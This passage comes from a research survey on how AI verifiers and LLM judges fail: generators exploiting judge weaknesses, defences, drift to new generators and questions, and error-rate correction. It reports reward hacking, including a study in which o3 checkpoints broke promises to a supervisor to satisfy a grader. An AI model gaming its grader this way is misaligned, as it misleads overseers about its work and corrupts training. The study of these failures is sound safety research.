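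Training against the whole panel was no better. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted more of them. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem outside training, where nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. A panel can still correct for a weakness that only one judge has, but it offers little protection when all the judges reward the same signs of plausibility.

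### Does a rationale make a verifier harder to fool?

Writing out a check did not consistently protect verifiers from accepting near-empty responses, such as a lone punctuation mark, even though these contain no steps to check. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason first and take a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51% of near-empty responses instead of 67%, but the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 40% instead of 13%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 13% to 88%.

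Huang and colleagues found that simple patterns, such as garbled text, fooled all the generative verifiers they tested, while discriminative ones were much more robust. They saw no exploitation in an RL run that used a discriminative verifier as the reward. One successful run doesn't show that such verifiers are safe in general. Like discriminative verifiers, the reward models that Gao and colleagues over-optimised output only a number.

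How a verifier uses its rationale matters more than whether it writes one. When Zhou asked Qwen3-4B to recompute each answer before judging it, the model still accepted 72% of wrong answers, and its "recalculation" tended to follow the answer it was supposed to check. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own final answer before making any comparison, even though the answer being checked was visible throughout.

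If the verifier commits to its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. A version that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the reward for DPO.

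This defence needs a verifier that can already solve the problem. On the coding problems, where the models wrote whole programs, committing to an answer first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The defence also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to proofs or essays.

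For open-ended writing, using a judge that reasons may only change how generators exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which generators exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. A generator trained against reasoning judges learned to write text that fooled both them and the stronger judge used as ground truth.

A verifier trained with the usual recipe may not learn to solve the problem independently, because the outcome filter checks only the verdict. A developer could keep only rationales that derive an answer independently before discussing the solution, but none of these studies tested that filter when answers were optimised against the verifier.

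### When a verifier chooses the training pairs

A verifier can also do harm when it only picks a fixed set of DPO pairs, so that training never searches for the verifier's weaknesses. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, sampled four solutions per question from models that read images and text. A frozen verifier, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them without an answer key. The highest- and lowest-scoring solutions for each question became the chosen and rejected texts.

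Optimising answers against an imperfect verifier improved one model on MathVista, a set of maths questions with pictures, by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many university subjects, the same procedure raised accuracy by 3.5 points on the training questions but lowered it by 1.4 points on new ones, averaged over six combinations of model and verifier. A developer who checked only the training questions would have missed this decline.

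The verifier's mistakes only partly explain the poor results on new MMMU questions. Even when the pairs were ordered by the true answers, the average gain was only 0.8 points, so this training taught the models little that carried over. The verifier's mistakes account for the difference of about 2 points between that gain and the average loss when the verifier ordered the pairs. The test had only 200 questions, so that loss amounts to about three questions.

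A reversed pair, where the wrong solution is the chosen one, does more damage as training proceeds. At the start, its gradient is equal in size and opposite in direction to the correct pair's. Later, if the model favours the correct solution by $\Delta$ nats more than the reference model does, the reversed pair's gradient is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as large as the correct pair's would be. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 22$, that is about nine times.

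As a remedy, Lin kept only pairs in which the verifier gave the chosen solution a high score. In one of the six combinations, this raised the share of chosen solutions that were correct from 41% to 64% and cut reversed pairs from 12% to under 5%. On new questions, the filtered pairs beat the unfiltered ones in all six combinations, and the average result changed from a loss to a gain of 1.0 point. Filtering by the difference between the two scores didn't work, because the scores can differ widely even when both solutions are bad.

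### Training a model to please its grader

In the cases so far, the generator has exploited the verifier's errors without a concept of what a verifier is. A capable model could instead learn the more general strategy of inferring what its verifier rewards and producing that. Its behaviour would look fine wherever the verifier was right, and it might adapt to a new verifier without further training.

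Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking. They used checkpoints from an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

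The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also increased on average across 14 coding evaluations, while preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

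These results are good evidence that RL made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. They don't show how often the model would act against its developers in ordinary use, because the researchers created the conflict and the trend varied between evaluations. The released o3 also had safety training, which these checkpoints lacked.

Training a model on exploits appears to strengthen its tendency to behave as it thinks the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had been trained to cheat on tests. Behaviour shifted towards whatever the grader was said to prefer by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. If exploiting a flawed verifier has a similar effect, repairing the verifier afterwards would remove the exploit but leave the model more inclined to look for another.

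## Judging answers unlike those in the training data

A verifier's accuracy can fall in use even if nobody optimises answers against it, because it may meet answers unlike those in its training data. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on one model's solutions to grade-school problems like Tim's. Any of these can then change:

- A newer or stronger model writes the solutions and makes different mistakes.
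- The questions are new, though of the same kind.
- The questions are harder.
- The questions come from another domain, such as law.
- The proportion of correct solutions rises or falls.

Several of these usually change together. Earlier sections gave examples: misleading code comments caused Aletheia's DPO verifier to make mistakes, one of Mahan and colleagues' judges did worse on unfamiliar pairs than it had before training, and implicit rewards can fail when only the wording changes.

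### When only the proportion of correct answers changes

As in the previous section's example of harder problems, a verifier's acceptances can become much less trustworthy while its error rates stay the same. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the generator:

| Answers that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are correct | Verdicts that are right |
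|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 33% | 88% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 85% |
| 20% | 53% | 3% | 82% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | 80.5% |

When 80% of answers are correct, users can trust the answers the verifier accepts, but a third of those it rejects are correct. When 20% are correct, nearly all the answers it rejects are wrong, but so are almost half of those it accepts.

The last column barely changes, so overall accuracy gives little warning. It can also make a nearly useless verifier look good because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge that accepts most answers can seem accurate when most answers are correct. For example, a judge that accepts 98% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones is right 89% of the time when 90% of the generator's answers are correct, but only 36% of the time when 30% are correct.

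If only the proportion of correct answers has changed, the developer can correct the verifier's scores without retraining, using the same rescaling of the odds that is needed after training on balanced data. For example, if only 10% of answers are now correct, a score of 0.8 from a verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers becomes 0.31. The correction assumes that right and wrong answers each still look as they did in the training data, which is usually false when the generator is new or the questions are harder.

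### Stronger generators and harder questions

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They prompted the verifiers without fine-tuning them, so their results show how hard the answers are to judge, separately from any mismatch with training data.

Stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to catch. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of the correct solutions from both, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution was correct by 3.0 for the weaker generator but by only 1.1 for the stronger one.

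The researchers think this happens because weak models make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. A language model they used to look for surface errors found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators.

On harder questions, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. Many verifiers work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging, and on hard questions their own answer is often wrong. Such an error appeared in 39% of the mistaken rejections on hard questions. The verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained also work out an "Expected Answer", so they probably have this weakness too.

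### How long a fine-tuned judge stays useful

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem for trained judges. It splits nine answer-generating models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition-style maths problems, the older models solved 17 to 26% of problems in one attempt and the newer ones 42 to 50%.

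Each training example paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, both from the same generator. GPT-4o wrote several judgements of each pair, and the researchers labelled a judgement correct if it picked the right solution. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B with SFT alone, with DPO alone, or with the two losses added together. They did not run SFT and then DPO as separate stages, so the combined loss is the closest they came to the usual recipe.

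Let $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ be judges trained on the older and newer models' solutions, and let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be accuracy on each group's solutions. The study's main measures are:

- Future-proofing, $A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$, is the change when an old judge meets newer solutions.
- Refresh advantage, $A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$, is the gain on newer solutions from training on them.
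- Backward compatibility, $A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$, is what a developer gains or loses on older solutions by switching to the new judge.
- Question generalisation is accuracy on unseen questions minus accuracy on new solutions to questions from the training set.

A judge gets credit only if it picks the right solution in both orders of presentation, so independent guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy on unseen DeepScaleR questions, averaged over the three base models:

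| Training | Old judge, older solutions | Old judge, newer solutions | New judge, newer solutions | New judge, older solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 31.6 | – | – |
| SFT | 46.5 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| DPO | 54.8 | 51.4 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT and DPO together | 62.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 61.6 |

All nine old judges did worse on newer solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges aren't future-proof. But the untrained models also did worse, by 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the newer solutions being harder to judge, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found.

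The training data still matters. Training on newer solutions raised accuracy on them by 5.2 points with DPO and 5.8 with the combined loss, but by only 1.1 with SFT. It lowered accuracy on older solutions by about half a point with DPO or the combined loss, and by 2.3 points with SFT. So replacing a judge trained on older solutions with one trained on newer solutions looks safe, at least when the training includes DPO.

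A judge trained on older solutions is also far better than an untrained one. DPO on older solutions raised accuracy on newer ones from 31.6% to 51.4%, about four fifths of the gain from DPO on newer solutions.

The results behind these averages differ widely between base models. With DPO alone, the old Llama judge scored 39.4% on older solutions, worse than with SFT (46.1%) and much worse than with both losses (58.5%). For the other two base models, DPO alone scored nearly as well as the combined loss. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so a single score has a standard error of about one point, and a difference of a point or two for one model could be sampling noise.

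### Unseen questions

The trained judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new generators. On average, accuracy was 2.5 points lower on unseen questions with SFT, 5.8 with DPO and 6.3 with the combined loss. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B with the combined loss. Training does seem to have caused these drops, since the untrained models scored almost the same on both sets of questions.

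A plausible explanation is that the judges partly learned the answers to the training questions, which would help them judge any new solution to the same questions. SFT had the smaller drop, but on unseen questions Mistral-24B trained on newer solutions still scored higher with DPO (69.7%) than with SFT (47.7%).

Singh and colleagues suggest training judges on the questions they are likely to be used on. This works for a fixed benchmark or for RL on a known set of problems, but it can't work for questions whose answers nobody knows. The score on unseen questions is therefore the one that matters for oversight.

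On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. Old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer solutions. The effects may be unusually large in mathematics, or knowledge questions may leave less room for subtle reasoning mistakes.

### Why the recipe is exposed

In this recipe, the developer samples solutions once, from the generators available at the time, so the training set contains none of the mistakes made by a better generator that arrives later. Sampling new verdicts during online RL doesn't fix this, because the verifier is still judging the same solutions.

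The recipe also trains on a narrow range of difficulty, because DPO gets no pairs from inputs whose verdicts are all right or all wrong. Singh and colleagues also required each input to contain one right and one wrong solution. With 20 attempts per question, the share of DeepScaleR questions that produced both ranged from 36% for Gemma-2-9B to 65% for Mistral-Small-24B. They then dropped every comparison on which GPT-4o's verdicts were all right or all wrong, which again removed the easiest and hardest cases.

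The most serious limit is that outcome labels exist only for answers someone can check. People most want a verifier for answers they can't check, but the recipe has no training data for those. If a developer can easily check every answer, a verifier adds little. *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a verifier, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that the evidence for scalable rewards is still concentrated in mathematics and code.

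*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this problem is hard to avoid. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, for example by judging whether an experiment reveals dishonesty in a model. People make systematic errors when they judge such tasks, so their approval isn't a reliable label. A developer can train a model on a similar task with known answers and hope that the skill transfers, but can't measure the transfer without a way to grade the real task.

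They worry less about ordinary drift between training and use, because a developer can keep training on data from use. For a verifier, that data again needs labels. When a new generator answers checkable problems, the developer can get those labels with more work, but more labelled data from checkable problems can't solve the move to uncheckable ones.

Two papers offer partial solutions to missing labels. *Veritas* describes a system in which a language model writes a verifier for each task. On four benchmarks, its verifiers agreed with the official ones more often than verifiers from seven simpler systems did, but nobody has yet trained a model against *Veritas*'s verifiers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* suggests splitting a task so that exact checkers handle the parts with definite answers and learned verifiers handle the rest.

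### From easy questions to hard ones

When hard questions lack labels, the main hope is that a verifier trained on easy questions will also work on hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained verifiers on the three easier levels of a set of competition problems, then used them to supervise a generator on harder problems by weighting votes among its solutions and providing rewards for RL.

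Labels for hard questions are worth avoiding if possible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites physics questions with definite answers that people who had a PhD or were studying for one got wrong up to 40% of the time. In the paper's experiments, models given easy examples did almost as well on hard questions as models given hard examples.

More recent results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. In their statistical model, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on its ability $b_j$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

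$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(b_j - d_i)$$

In one study, researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Training transferred best to neighbouring bins and less well as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes leaving a model worse than before training. Difficulty for models was only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Training questions chosen because people find them easy may therefore not be easy for models.

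*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain SFT. Kordi and colleagues used only SFT, so the two papers may not conflict. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that training on hard maths problems beat training on easy ones at every level of difficulty, which is a reason to use labels for hard problems where they exist. Without them, the useful comparison is between training on easy problems and not training at all.

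All three recent papers tested models that solve problems, and verifiers may behave differently. According to Kordi and colleagues, the 2024 work found that reward models could transfer from easy to hard problems even where fine-tuned solvers might not. One reason to expect this is that some checks, such as whether each step follows from the last, are the same on easy and hard problems.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for verifiers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered recent olympiad problems, mostly ones that ask for a proof. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A 72-billion-parameter step-level verifier scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on an older, easier benchmark, but only 37.3 on this one, where random guessing would give 50. The questions, the generators and the kind of answer all differed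 between the two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop.

Weak verifiers failed by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones. Someone using such a verifier to check proofs they couldn't follow would get approval almost every time.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifying is easier than solving, because when the three generators graded their own solutions, the share of steps a model graded correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, since a model that accepts every step grades correctly exactly the steps it wrote correctly. The result shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes without rejecting too many good steps, but not that they could check proofs well beyond their ability to write them.

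Developers can at least test transfer on tasks whose true answers are known but weren't used to train the verifier. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can grade, and research questions settled after the model's training cutoff. Success on these would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the verifier can judge answers to tasks that no expert can grade.

### Moving a judge to a new domain

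When labels exist in the new domain, further DPO can adapt a judge to it with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Wang, Xu and colleagues used it to train SFR-Judge-8B to judge responses based on a supplied document. They varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.7 and found that lower values gave higher accuracy in the new domain and slightly lower accuracy on the seven general benchmarks. The judge did best in the new domain at $\beta = 0.01$, where it scored 55.6% against 55.3% for OpenAI's o1, and its loss on the general benchmarks was still small.

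The trade-off may be mild only in this case. SFR-Judge had already learned tasks similar to judging whether a response fits a document, and 12,500 pairs is a small number compared with its original 680,000. A developer moving a maths verifier to medicine should expect to lose more performance on maths, and should keep a maths test set to measure the loss.

### Refreshing the data

Singh and colleagues tested whether a developer can update an old judge instead of replacing it. They took the judges trained with DPO for three passes over older solutions and gave them one more pass over newer ones. The table gives accuracy on unseen DeepScaleR questions, averaged over the three base models:

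| Judge | Newer solutions | Older solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on older solutions | 51.4 | 54.8 |
| Trained on older, then newer | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Trained on newer solutions only | 56.6 | 54.4 |

They conclude that continued training gives a more balanced judge and removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch. The scores support the first claim, though part of the better balance comes from lower accuracy on older solutions. The scores don't support the second claim, because the judges retrained from scratch were still 3.9 points better on newer solutions. The retrained judges had three passes over the newer data and the updated ones only one, so a longer update might close the gap.

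The updates used $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, two of the three base models did worse on newer solutions, the opposite of what SFR-Judge's experiment suggests. No single value of $\beta$ seems to suit every update, so developers will have to try several.

With an answer key, refreshing the verifier mostly takes compute. The developer samples solutions to the old questions from the new generator, labels them automatically and trains again. Adding new questions at the same time is probably worth the effort, because unseen questions caused larger drops than new generators did.

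### Measuring error rates on current answers

To check whether a verifier needs updating, a developer can label a small random sample of the answers it currently judges and measure its error rates separately on right and wrong answers.

The same rates can correct the verifier's estimate of how often a generator is right. If the verifier accepts a share $T$ of correct answers and $F$ of wrong ones, and a share $a$ of answers is correct, then its acceptance rate is $p = aT + (1-a)F$. Solving for $a$ gives

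$$a = \frac{p - F}{T - F}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with $T$ and $F$ estimated from answers that people have graded as well as the judge. If $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.2$, an acceptance rate of 62% implies that 60% of answers are correct. Dividing by $T - F$ magnifies every error in the inputs, by a factor of 1.4 here and by 10 when $T - F$ is only 0.1.

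The correction is inaccurate if the verifier's acceptance rates were measured on a different generator's answers. Suppose a new generator is also right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler, so the verifier accepts 50% of them. The overall acceptance rate is then 74%, and correcting it with the old rates gives 77%, which is even further from the true 60%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports differences of this size in practice. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a $T - F$ of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one biology comparison, using one set of rates for both generators gave a confident estimate that the better generator was worse.

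Fresh labels from each generator avoid this, but then the correction saves less work than it seems to. With 200 labelled answers and the rates above, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, the same as ignoring the verifier and counting the correct answers among the 200. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the share correct in the labelled sample, $\bar{c}$, and adjusts it by how much the verifier's acceptance rate differs between all answers and the labelled ones:

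$$\hat a = \bar{c} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

With the best choice of $\lambda$ and plenty of unlabelled answers, the standard error in this example falls to about 2.5 points, as if the developer had labelled twice as many answers.

### Leaving some answers undecided

A verifier can also abstain and pass doubtful answers to a person. One rule is to sample four verdicts and abstain unless they all agree. The verifier in the earlier example reliably judges 60% of cases and guesses between "Yes" and "No" on the rest. Four independent guesses agree one time in eight, so the rule keeps 65% of cases. Accuracy on those is 96%, compared with 80% on all cases.

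The rule works only if the verifier's mistakes are inconsistent. The verifier may accept a strong generator's coherent but wrong solution four times in a row. Disagreement between models can reveal some of these mistakes without labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, where models have to recall the answer themselves, stronger verifiers did better. Neither kind of disagreement helps when all the models make the same mistake, as the judges in Zhou's panel often did.

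Abstention also has drawbacks. *Veritas* compared several systems for writing verifiers on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The system whose verifiers judged best ranked near the bottom overall because a third of the answers received no verdict. For oversight, a missing verdict is useful only if someone can judge the answer instead, and on the hardest questions there may be no such person.
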